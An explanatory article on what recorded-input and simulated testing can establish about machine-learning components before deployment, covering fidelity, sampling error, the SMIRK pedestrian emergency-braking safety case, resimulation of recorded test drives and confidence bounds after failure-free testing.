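# Fully virtual simulation for testing machine-learning components: what it can and cannot establish before deployment

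## What it means to test a model on recorded inputs

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The simplest way to test one is to run it alone on an ordinary computer. For example, an engineer testing an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to pictures, loads a photograph of a bicycle from disk, runs the classifier and records the label. The camera plays no further part, and the label has no effect on anything. Repeating this for thousands of pictures gives a score. Developers of driver-assistance systems, hospital software and chat services use such scores when deciding whether a model is ready for use.

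How well such a score predicts behaviour in use depends on what the test leaves out. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS, a British and Japanese project), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) distinguish four levels of test by how much of the real system and its surroundings each includes.

| Level | What the model runs on | Where its inputs come from | Example |
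|---|---|---|---|
| Fully virtual simulation | An ordinary computer | Electronic data only | A classifier on a PC with a picture file |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The real device, or one like it | Surroundings that are partly or wholly artificial | A self-driving vehicle in a room full of monitors |
| Controlled real-world trial | The real device, or one like it | A real place under the testers' control | A test track |
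| Open real-world trial | The real device | Public surroundings, with no control over conditions | A public road |

Realism increases and control decreases from the top of the table to the bottom. On a test track, the inputs are real and may include unplanned events, but engineers find it much harder to repeat a result or locate a fault. Tests on public roads also put other people at risk.

The first level covers two different arrangements. Bloomfield and colleagues use "fully virtual" to describe the classifier and its picture file, and later a simulated road where a golf cart's software drives among virtual cars and pedestrians. The classifier's answer doesn't change the picture, but on the simulated road a decision to brake changes what the software sees a moment later.

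In a recorded-input test, a model runs alone on stored inputs, and its outputs do not affect the inputs that follow. If the model is f and the inputs are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, all the inputs exist before the test starts, and the model only adds the outputs f(x₁), f(x₂), f(x₃). In a closed-loop simulation, the outputs change a simulated world, which then produces the next inputs, so x₂ does not exist until the simulator has computed the consequences of f(x₁). Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between feedback and a fixed sequence of recordings in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a mapping of 235 studies.

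Recorded-input tests and closed-loop simulation have other common names, but these are not used consistently. Many papers on driving call recorded-input tests "offline" or "open-loop" and closed-loop simulation "online". In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024), "offline" testing can take place in the field, on a second copy of the robot's software. Car developers call it resimulation when they run new software on sensor data from earlier drives. A silent trial, or shadow mode, is outside the virtual level because the model runs on live inputs in the field. Its developers store the outputs, and nobody acts on them.

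The same distinction applies to tests of language models. A fixed list of questions is a recorded-input test, but an AI agent that opens files and runs commands partly determines what it will read next. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, left tests of agents out of its best-practice document because they raise further questions of method, such as how to configure the sandbox in which the agent works.

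### The steps of a recorded-input test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a camera component notices people in a marked area. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives a method for building a safety case for such a component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One sample requirement in AMLAS that fits this example is that the component must identify any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

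The developer first chooses pictures and labels them with the correct answers, called the ground truth, which will be used to judge the model's outputs. The pictures have to resemble the intended use, so AMLAS suggests written data requirements, for instance that the camera be in the same position as on the vehicle, and that the set include sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and urban street lighting. A separate team should keep the final test pictures away from the people who build the model, because developers who see them tend to fix the model's errors on those pictures and neglect the general problem. The US standards institute NIST launched an evaluation programme using blind test data in 2026 with a similar aim, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

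Next the developer freezes the model, so that the score belongs to one identifiable version. In draft guidance described by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the US regulator of medical devices asks developers to record which version they tested and how it differs from the one they release. Even small differences between versions can change which inputs a model gets wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to sort network traffic into clean sessions and attacks, then retrained it on additional data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent. Yet the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the earlier version had got right, which the two averages alone would not have revealed.

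The frozen model then receives the inputs in order. The order does not matter for single photographs, but a system that tracks a pedestrian through video needs the frames in the order the camera recorded them. The computer stores every output, preferably with the model's confidence value, so that the developer can later change the threshold for reporting a person without running the model again.

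Scoring compares the stored outputs with the labels. One overall percentage is rarely enough, because a model can miss people who are there (false negatives) or report people who are not (false positives), and changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Two common measures capture these errors separately. Recall is the share of the people present that the model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct. Some errors are also more harmful than others. AMLAS points out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70.

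The last step is to compare the score with the requirement, allowing for sampling error. Suppose the model was right on 940 of 1,000 pictures, an accuracy of 0.94 against a required 0.93. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent cases is √(p(1−p)/n), here about 0.0075. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from roughly 0.925 to 0.955, and the true accuracy may be below the requirement. With 10,000 pictures and the same score, the interval would narrow to 0.935–0.945, entirely above the requirement, and the result would be secure, at least for pictures drawn in the same way. NIST has published a statistical method for making estimates of this kind for language models, and tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks.

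### Verification and validation

Testing a model on recorded inputs is a form of verification, which checks whether the component meets its stated requirement. Validation concerns whether that requirement is right for the use. Packt's *Verification and Validation* repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's well-known question for verification, "have we built the system right?" The corresponding question for validation is whether the engineers have built the right system. The Johner Institute, a medical-device consultancy, gives the example of a defibrillator that satisfies every requirement when professionals use it in an operating theatre but fails when a layperson needs it on a wet street at night.

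A test on stored pictures cannot show whether 0.93 is enough, because that depends on what the rest of the system does with the output. AMLAS describes a pedestrian detector with a required accuracy of 80 per cent, in a car that acts on the majority result from several successive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five frames, the detector makes the same error in each and the majority vote does not help. The 80 per cent requirement may therefore be more than enough or dangerously low, and a test on single frames cannot show which. To validate such a requirement, AMLAS recommends expert review, or simulating a system that performs exactly at the required level so that engineers can observe the consequences.

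Validating the finished product requires even more. In the scheme of Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), representative operators must use it in a representative environment. Machine-learning developers use the word "validation" differently, which can cause confusion. They may use it for curating data or tuning a model, as DLA Piper notes, and a "validation accuracy" in a research paper is usually irrelevant to whether the product meets anyone's needs.

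### Six kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a chosen property of a test matches the same property in the field, so a test can have high fidelity in one property and low fidelity in another. Six properties matter for recorded inputs: the input signal, the computing hardware, timing, interaction, the mix of situations and the ground truth.

A camera's lens, sensor, image processing and file compression all affect the input a model receives. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) placed five phones before a screen in a darkened room and photographed the same pictures with each. The pictures showed five kinds of object, including bottles, purses and backpacks. The same classifier, run on all the photographs, had similar accuracy for every phone, between 59 and 64 per cent. But for 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures, it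 was right on one phone's photograph and wrong on another's. It even labelled two photographs of a water bottle differently, as "bubble" and "water bottle", though one untouched phone had taken them a second apart. Differences in image processing and compression explained most of the disagreement between phones. The percentages will not carry over to other models, because the experiment used a single small classifier and few kinds of object. But it shows that a stored picture from one camera is a weak substitute for a picture of the same object from another.

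Computing hardware made far less difference in the same work. When Cidon and colleagues gave identical stored files to five phones with different processors, the answers differed on 0.64 per cent of them. These differences came from how the phones decoded JPEG files and disappeared with another file format. Hardware matters more directly when a network that runs comfortably on a desktop computer is too large for the chip in a car. The developers must then build a smaller model, so the original score is for a model that they will not ship.

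A recorded-input test leaves out timing almost entirely, because the model receives each picture only after it has finished with the last one. On a street, the scene keeps changing while the model runs. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly three metres in a fifth of a second, so a correct detection that arrives that late gives a position the car has already left. According to AMLAS, engineers cannot fully test a real-time requirement on the model alone and need to test the integrated component.

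Interaction is the effect of the model's outputs on its later inputs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot that has to pick up and wash a cup. As the arm reaches out, it may hide the cup from the robot's own camera, and a slight push reveals how the cup responds to force. A recording of somebody else's reach doesn't contain these effects of the robot's own movements. How much a recorded-input test loses by leaving out interaction depends on the task. A program that reads postcodes on envelopes doesn't affect the next envelope, so its test loses nothing by leaving out interaction.

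The mix of situations is the proportion in which easy and hard cases occur. A difference between the mix in the test and the mix in the field is called distribution shift, and it can change a score even if the model stays the same. A detector that is right on 98 per cent of daytime pictures and 70 per cent of night-time ones scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70 = 95.2 per cent on a test set that is nine-tenths daytime. For a delivery firm that does two-fifths of its driving in the dark, it will score 86.8 per cent. Developers who know both the separate scores and the new proportions can calculate the new score in the same way. They cannot do this for situations missing from the test set, such as X-ray images from a machine that none of the sampled hospitals owned. Engineers limit the problem by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and checking the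 test set against it.

Ground truth can itself be wrong, so a test can count a correct output as an error. AMLAS cites a study by Krause and colleagues of a model that reads images of the retina. The labels first came from a majority vote among three specialists, and later from the same three discussing the cases until they agreed. With the new labels, the model's errors fell by 30 per cent in relative terms. In other tasks, the right answer is partly a convention. A pedestrian covers many pixels, so a test of whether a detector places her within 50 centimetres of her true position needs a rule for which part of her body marks that position.

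### False confidence and false alarms

The reality gap is the difference between the results of a virtual test and those of the corresponding real execution. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it can mislead. A virtual test that is easier than reality creates false confidence because failures that will occur in the field do not appear. Flaws in the test itself cause false alarms, which are failures the real system would never suffer, and engineers spend their time on faults in the test.

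Testing on recorded inputs can produce both false confidence and false alarms. A set of daytime pictures won't reveal that a detector works poorly at night. A frame-by-frame score counts a miss in every frame where a passing cyclist hides a pedestrian, but these misses may be harmless if the car keeps track of where the pedestrian was a moment earlier. False confidence is more serious when safety is at stake, because the failure first appears in public use, but enough false alarms can lead a developer to reject a sound model or stop trusting the test.

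Failures that occur only in the test and failures that occur only in the field can cancel out in an average. If a model fails on 50 of 1,000 stored inputs and on 50 entirely different cases among the matching 1,000 in the field, both scores are 95 per cent, but the test has predicted none of the real failures. The experiment by Cidon and colleagues came close to this pattern: accuracy was similar on each phone, but the errors occurred on different pictures. Showing that a virtual test predicts behaviour therefore requires comparing individual cases, because similar totals are weak evidence.

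### Why developers use such tests anyway

The strongest reason to test a model on recorded or generated images is to avoid danger. Engineers can show a detector a child stepping out between parked cars without putting a child in the road. Such tests also save time and money. A computer can do in an afternoon what would take a test fleet months, and demonstrating safety by road driving alone would take an impractical number of miles. Bloomfield and colleagues also list early use and full monitoring among the strengths of virtual tests. A model can run on stored data before the vehicle around it exists, and engineers can inspect every aspect of its performance and locate faults. In *Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai say developers should state what role each kind of simulation plays in their safety case and justify how much they trust it.

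A test on recorded inputs can be repeated a year later with exactly the same data. This is an advantage even over closed-loop simulation, where some simulators give different outcomes on successive runs of the same scenario. Bloomfield and colleagues could identify the 784 sessions that their network had unlearned because both versions of the network had classified the same data.

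## A pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. Its working target of 0.93 accuracy comes from a sample requirement in AMLAS. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, images and a complete safety case for its detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Few automotive systems are this open to outsiders, so SMIRK is a good example for tracing each step from a hazard to a test result.

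SMIRK's radar tracks objects in front of the car, and its software calculates how soon the car would hit each one. If the time is under four seconds, a neural network examines the latest camera image and draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. A second network checks whether the object resembles the training images, and a few simple rules remove impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

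The team followed AMLAS through its six stages: defining the component's role in the system, writing its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and putting it into the complete system. Each stage ends with a written argument, and the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

### From the hazard to the requirements

In a hazard workshop, the team found that SMIRK could hurt people in two ways, by missing a pedestrian or by braking for something harmless, which they called ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking, and a car behind may hit the vehicle. An earlier paper on the system, *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), therefore treated ghost braking as the main hazard. That ranking depends on an attentive driver and would not apply to a car without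 one.

SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its machine-learning component must therefore identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to a collision. To avoid braking for anything else, the component must also reject objects unlike those in its training data.

Borg and colleagues then set numerical targets. Within 80 metres, the component had to find pedestrians with an accuracy of 93 per cent, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and raise no more than one false alarm per thousand images. Within 50 metres, it could miss at most 7 per cent of them. It had to process ten images a second, and in 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it could miss a pedestrian no more than once. For robustness, it also had to work whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose.

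The team took the 93 per cent target from AMLAS and adapted most of the others from earlier research. It checked that the targets were workable for SMIRK but did not calculate them from an acceptable number of collisions. AMLAS acknowledges that engineers generally cannot measure risk directly on a model and have to translate it into something they can count.

### The data and the held-out test set

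SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The data requirements follow from this domain and cover relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. The images had to match the position and format of the car's camera. They had to include pedestrians at 10 to 100 metres, from every angle and sometimes only partly in view. The team also set requirements on gender and age. Each label had to be a box that contained the whole pedestrian and was at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest such box.

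Scripts in the simulator generated the images. Eight human figures each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, while the car stood still and its camera recorded ten frames a second. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which SMIRK was supposed to ignore. The simulator produced the ground truth automatically from its record of which pixels belonged to the pedestrian, which avoided disagreements between human labellers.

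Borg and colleagues split the data by the figure shown, because neighbouring video frames are almost identical and a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the test set. They trained the detector on a casually dressed man, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in business clothes. The developers used two other adults in their internal tests. The final verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, plus cubes and pyramids. Engineers from a different company, who had not helped develop the model, led the verification.

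This separation is strict by the standards of the field, but it leaves only three people in the verification set's 208,884 images. Testing on these images can show a good deal about how distance and angle affect the detector, but much less about how well it would detect other people.

### Precision, recall and false alarms per image

Scoring a box is harder than scoring a label such as "bicycle", because the box can be partly right. Borg and colleagues divided the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover together. They counted a result of at least 0.5 as a correct detection and anything lower as a false alarm.

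The table gives the verification counts for everything within 80 metres, first for the detector alone and then with the check for unfamiliar objects. The last three rows are calculated from the counts.

| | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 158,066 | 158,066 |
| Pedestrians found | 151,976 | 149,214 |
| Pedestrians missed | 210 | 2,972 |
| False alarms | 330 | 23 |
| Recall: found ÷ (found + missed) | 99.86% | 98.05% |
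| Precision: found ÷ (found + false alarms) | 99.78% | 99.98% |
| False alarms ÷ images | 0.21% | 0.015% |

False alarms per image replace the more familiar false-positive rate, which divides false alarms by the number of cases where the right answer was "nothing there". An image has no sensible number of such cases, because there are countless places where the detector could have drawn a box and was right not to.

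On its own, the detector raised twice as many false alarms as the requirement allowed. Adding the check brought false alarms within the limit, and the component still missed only 3.2 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, against a permitted 7. The target for correct detections was 93 per cent. Borg and colleagues divided correct detections by all images, including those with no pedestrian, and the component reached 94.4 per cent even on this harsher measure. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. In the simulator runs, the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the time available, although a car's own computer might be slower.

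It is less clear whether the component met the requirement on consecutive images. The requirement's text allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of five-image runs, but the results use a limit of 3 per cent. The detector alone had two or more misses in 0.13 per cent of runs, which is within both limits. With the check, the figure was 2.3 per cent, which is within only the 3 per cent limit. The independent verification concluded that the component met every requirement, but for this one the conclusion holds only if the team intended the 3 per cent limit.

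### Results by slice

A slice is a subset of test images that share a property. Borg and colleagues reported separate results for near and distant pedestrians, for walkers and runners, for men, women and children, and for people only partly in view.

The detector was weak on partly visible pedestrians. In 1,031 images, about 0.5 per cent of the set, the pedestrian touched the edge of the picture. The detector found 866 of them, a recall of 84 per cent, and with the check it found only 78 per cent. Its recall over all pedestrians was 97.9 per cent. If it had missed all 1,031, that figure would still have been 97.5 per cent, so even a total failure on these images would hardly have shown in the overall score. These images matter more than their small share suggests because they show people close to the car. Without the check, the detector missed 165 pedestrians at the edge of the picture and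 165 within 50 metres, so these were probably the same people.

The paper calls this slice "occluded", but it covers only people entering or leaving the camera's view. SMIRK's road has no parked vans, so the 84 per cent figure can't be used to predict how the detector would perform when a pedestrian is standing behind one.

Slices can also explain an apparent weakness. With the check in place, recall for the child was 93.6 per cent, the lowest of the three figures. Nearly all the misses occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the required range, where a child covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, recall was 99.4 per cent.

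The slices for men and women are harder to interpret. Each contains only one simulated person. The man is a construction worker, so the effect of his sex can't be separated from that of his clothes. There is no slice for lighting because the sun's position is fixed in the simulation. A detector for real streets would need separate scores for dusk, headlights and dark coats, with enough different people in each slice to tell these effects apart.

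### The check for unfamiliar objects

The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. It learned from the training images, so it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, and rejects the object if this exceeds 0.004.

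The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed so little of the image that the check missed it. They then used only the area inside the detector's bounding box. The results were so unreliable at close range that SMIRK applies the check only to objects at least 10 metres away.

The autoencoder check rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification set, but it also caused SMIRK to miss 2,762 more pedestrians. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. His appearance is a likely cause, since the autoencoder had learned from three people in casual and business clothes, and the check cannot tell an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it also keeps treating that object as anomalous, so one bad frame can prevent braking for the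 whole encounter. Borg and colleagues regard handing the decision back to the driver as the acceptable response in such cases, which again assumes that the driver is watching the road.

### Altered images and injected faults

Slices rely on variation that the test set already contains. Engineers can create more by input perturbation. They take an image with a known answer, change it in a way that should not affect the answer, and run the model again. For example, slightly blurring a picture of a pedestrian should not stop the model from detecting her. Engineers can increase the blur step by step to find the point at which the detector misses her. AMLAS recommends changes with a practical meaning, such as the blur from dirt on a lens. Even a mathematically sound proof that a network tolerates a change of 0.06 in each pixel value is of little use for predicting how it will perform in rain.

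Fault injection imitates the failure of a part. The engineers might send the component a black frame, repeat the same frame for two seconds, or shift the radar reading to one side. The right response may be to reject the input or warn the driver, so the test covers the whole component and not only the detector's accuracy.

SMIRK's data requirements include examples that reflect known system failures. Its system tests randomly varied each scenario's numerical settings, such as the pedestrian's walking speed, by up to 10 per cent, but these variations do not simulate faults. The published results include no systematic tests of camera or radar failures, and the operational design domain excludes even dirt on the sensors. The safety case therefore offers little evidence about how the system performs with damaged equipment.

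### From a missed image to a collision

After testing the detector on stored images, Borg and colleagues tested it within the complete braking system in closed-loop simulation. They selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, so that every pair of conditions was covered, and added 13 scenarios with shapes. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for a shape.

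In two of the 25, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which had hardly slowed when it reached her. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The detector made no error in either case.

A detection counted as an error can also lead to the right braking decision. One of the paper's examples of a false alarm is a box that lies on a real pedestrian but is much too small. If that pedestrian were in the car's path, braking would be correct.

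The number of collisions that genuine misses cause depends on when the misses occur. SMIRK receives ten images a second, so it receives 40 in the last four seconds before an impact. Suppose the detector misses 80 images. If it misses one in each of 80 encounters, each miss delays braking by at most a tenth of a second, or about two metres at 70 km/h. With the same recall, the misses could instead fill two encounters completely, and SMIRK would not brake in either.

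SMIRK's misses clustered. With the check, it missed just under 2 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.4 per cent of five-image runs would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 2.3 per cent, roughly six times as high.

A collision rate also depends on how often dangerous situations arise. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, estimate risk by multiplying three quantities for each kind of scenario and adding up the results:

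risk = Σ (exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the crash)

The detector's errors affect only the probability of a crash, which also depends on the brakes, the road surface and the driver. Exposure, or how often such encounters occur, has to be estimated from records of real traffic. SMIRK's scenarios systematically cover a range of speeds and distances, but there is no claim that their proportions match real pedestrian behavior, so nobody could calculate a collision rate from its results.

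Researchers have recently tried to make scores on recorded inputs better reflect danger. *EPSM* (2025) describes a constructed scene in which a perception system fails to detect the one vehicle on a collision course. As the vehicle approaches, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while a proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes weighting each error by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid a crash.

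These scores improve on counting every miss equally, but they need assumptions about how the car and other road users will move. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) also compares its measure with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, which is a sensible further step. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that a good perception score does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

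### What a real road would require

The SMIRK tests support the claim that the detector, with its check, meets its stated requirements inside a narrow simulated domain, although the doubt about consecutive images remains. Simulated images are proper evidence for this claim because SMIRK is meant to operate only in the simulator. Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle, and they did not systematically analyse how the safety case would transfer to one.

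Borg and colleagues are most concerned about the examples of things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road records bins, signposts, shadows and animals without anyone planning it. In the simulator, objects appear only if a script puts them there, and the background barely changes apart from drifting clouds. A low false-alarm rate against five geometric shapes is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a real street. The simulated radar is also simplified, with every pedestrian returning the same signal and every shape returning that of a simple sphere. Borg and colleagues accept that more elaborate signals might have changed the system results. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had found that very similar scenarios could have considerably different outcomes in two simulators.

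SMIRK's developers expect its requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change most. They would have to collect images of far more than eight people, taken with the car's camera in all the weather and light the car would meet. They would also need images of pedestrians who sit, fall or stop halfway, since SMIRK covers only upright people moving steadily. The component would then have to run on the car's computer and work with its brakes. The AMLAS guidance is to test on the real system or with hardware-in-the-loop wherever possible, because simulators represent sensor noise and worn, slippery surfaces poorly.

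Op den Camp and de Gelder add tests on a proving ground and on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring after release. They also want evidence from a credibility assessment that the simulation tools are accurate.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies similar argument patterns to an object detector for automated valet parking and calculates how much confidence the evidence gives each claim. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that earlier safety cases, including SMIRK's, are hard to apply to driving models that take instructions in ordinary language. Borg and colleagues could compare each of SMIRK's boxes with one correct box, but an instruction to pull over somewhere safe may have several good outcomes.

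## New driver-assistance software run on recorded test drives

SMIRK's simulated road has none of the bins, shadows and signposts that a camera picks up in real traffic. Car manufacturers include these in tests through resimulation, also called data replay. A fleet of test cars records camera and radar data on public roads, and engineers later run each new version of the software on the same recordings.

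The method is useful for testing emergency braking because unwanted braking, which SMIRK's developers called ghost braking, is so rare on real roads that engineers need enormous driving distances to find it. According to Driving Vision News' *Report AEB Workshop Detroit* (2025), manufacturers will need simulation for the huge task of checking for unwanted braking under the new US rule on emergency braking.

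### From the fleet to the comparison

In a press release, BMW Group describes a fleet of about 80 cars and a collection of data from two million kilometres of real driving. At an average of 50 km/h, that is 40,000 hours of driving. BMW uses over 230 petabytes of storage and more than 100,000 processor cores to reprocess this data, along with 240 million simulated kilometres.

In a replay, the new software produces its usual outputs, such as a list of objects, a warning or a request to brake, but they don't control a car. Another program then searches the stored outputs for errors and for differences from the previous version, because people cannot review them all. Waymo, the robotaxi company, automatically runs new release candidates on millions of miles of driving data and uses analysis programs to pick out the relevant cases, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering*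 (2022).

Much smaller replays are useful too. The documentation page *Process replay* describes a test for comma.ai's driver-assistance software that uses one recorded segment for each make of car. The test compares each program's output with a stored output that the developers consider good. If anything differs, the test fails, and the developers check whether they intended the change. If they did, they replace the stored output. The test only detects changes in behaviour, so people have to judge whether a change is an improvement.

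These comparisons work only if nothing but the software differs between two runs. A driving system consists of many programs running at once, and if they finish in a different order, the same version can give different outputs on the same recording. *Simulate, Validate, Repeat* (Phillips, 2026) describes a replay tool that can force a strict order of execution for regression tests, or reproduce the original order to investigate an incident. A simple check is to run the old version twice on the same recording and count the differences between the outputs.

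### Valid up to the first intervention

Suppose a person drove the test car at 70 km/h, and the new software, run on the recording, requests full braking for the shadow of a bridge. Up to that moment, the software has requested no change to the car's motion, so its inputs are the same as they would have been on the road. The request is therefore good evidence that the software would brake unnecessarily there.

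Once the software requests braking, the recording no longer matches what a real car would encounter. After one second of braking at 8 metres per second squared, a real car would be four metres behind the recorded one and travelling 29 km/h slower. If the software requests braking again at that point, nobody can tell whether it would have done so in a real car. Engineers should therefore count the first request and ignore what follows until a separate situation begins.

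Replay is also valid for testing detection, because recognising a pedestrian does not move the car. It is valid for testing when a warning sounds, but the recording doesn't contain the driver's reaction. Cruise control and lane keeping are much harder to test this way because they adjust the car continually. A new version departs from the recorded drive almost at once, and small errors can then grow. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* limits open-loop replay to perception and localisation (working out where the car is). This limit is a little too strict for emergency braking, where replay can also test the first decision to brake.

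Deciding whether that first request was unwanted can still be difficult. In a closed-loop simulation, engineers can run a situation with and without the intervention and see whether a collision follows. Betschinske and Peters (2025) point out that recorded drives are harder to judge because the driver may have intervened. If the driver braked half a second after the software's request and no collision followed, there might still have been one had the driver not braked. Engineers often ask people to label such cases, so the count of unwanted braking requests depends partly on the labellers' judgement.

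A similar problem arises when the old software was controlling the car during the recording. If the old version braked for a pedestrian and the new one doesn't, the rest of the recording shows a car that has already slowed down. Engineers can see that the new version did not request braking, but not whether it would have done so a moment later if the car had not slowed down.

Engineers can try to extend a recording by simulating what would have happened next. The other road users then have to respond to the car's new behaviour. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) describes a self-driving car that drives more slowly than it did in the recording. The car behind follows its recorded path and hits it, a collision that exists only in the test. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes simulated road users that react, partly to avoid false alarms of this kind.

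Koenig, Gutbrod and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, use the later part of a recording to identify what each surrounding driver intended. They then start a simulation from the real scene and give the simulated drivers those intentions. Bach, Holzäpfel and colleagues (2017), in *Reactive-Replay Approach for Verification and Validation of Closed-Loop Control Systems*, reuse recorded drives in closed-loop simulation to assess successive versions of a predictive cruise control, which plain replay could not do. They report that this substantially reduced test driving in early development. These methods are closed-loop simulations that begin with a real scene, so their results also depend on the models of the car and the other drivers.

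### Changed sensors, old traffic and missing raw data

In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, written with the car supplier Continental, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) assess ten ways to reduce test driving. They call resimulation, which runs new software on recorded drives, a "virtual field operational test". If engineers have validated the replay and changed only the software, they do not need a new road test for every version, but they still need a full road test if they change the sensors.

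Even small changes in a sensor's resolution, its position on the car or the vehicle's vibration can affect its measurements. Cidon and colleagues saw the same problem with phone cameras. ZF (2021), another supplier, announced a system that transforms recordings into inputs "as seen" by new sensors. But Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of how it works, and no method in the scientific literature for showing that old data are valid for new hardware. They conclude that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road tests.

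Traffic also changes. Recordings made before electric scooters became common contain few of them, so a detector could pass on those recordings and still regularly miss scooters. Running more software versions on the old recordings will not reveal this problem, so the manufacturer has to keep adding new drives.

Often the manufacturer never stored the raw data. dSPACE (2020), which sells test equipment, gives a rate of 40 gigabits per second, or 18 terabytes an hour, for a car with a fairly simple set of sensors. AWS's *Scaling Automated Driving data processing and data management with BMW Group* mentions over a billion kilometres of "perception data" from BMW's customers, 500 times the two million kilometres in the test collection. If such data contain only the objects that the car recognised, they are of little use for testing a new detector, because they leave out any pedestrian the old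 software missed.

Rebuilding a drive from a list of objects can also change the result. Wagner, Groh and others, working with colleagues at BMW, examined this on a real drive in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving* (2019). Their test car was driving itself at 100 km/h when another car cut in from the left and braked. They recorded positions from the test car's own sensors and, for comparison, from a satellite system accurate to a centimetre. They then converted both records into smooth paths, rebuilt the scene in a simulator and ran the same driving software in it.

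On the road the software had only braked, but in the simulator the same software reacted about a second earlier and started to change lane. The car's sensors had placed the other vehicle about 1.4 metres too far away, but at 100 km/h this error explains only 0.05 seconds of the difference. Wagner and colleagues traced most of the difference to a delay in the sensors' estimates of the other vehicle's speed and direction. Fitting a smooth path had removed that delay, so the software detected the other vehicle's braking sooner in the simulator than on the road.

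The calculated accident risk on the real drive was more than ten times that in either simulation. The simulations gave false confidence because of a step that made the data cleaner. Wagner and colleagues also simulated 300 small variations of the scene, but the calculated risks clustered around the simulated result rather than the real one, so more simulated runs did not correct the error. The result concerns one manoeuvre and one system, so the factor of ten will not apply elsewhere. But it is a strong reason to keep the raw signals, or at least the objects with their original errors and delays.

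### What driving without a failure proves

Suppose the replay is valid and the new software runs on 100,000 km of recordings without one unwanted braking. The true rate is probably not zero, since a longer test might have found an event. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to calculate how high the rate could be before a result with no events became unlikely.

If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

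(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If unwanted braking occurs at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in d kilometres is e^(−rd), and the upper limit on r is again about 3/d. A 100,000 km test with no unwanted braking therefore supports a claim that the rate is below about one per 33,000 km, but not that it is below one per 100,000 km. Software with a rate of one per 33,000 km would complete the test without an event about one time in twenty.

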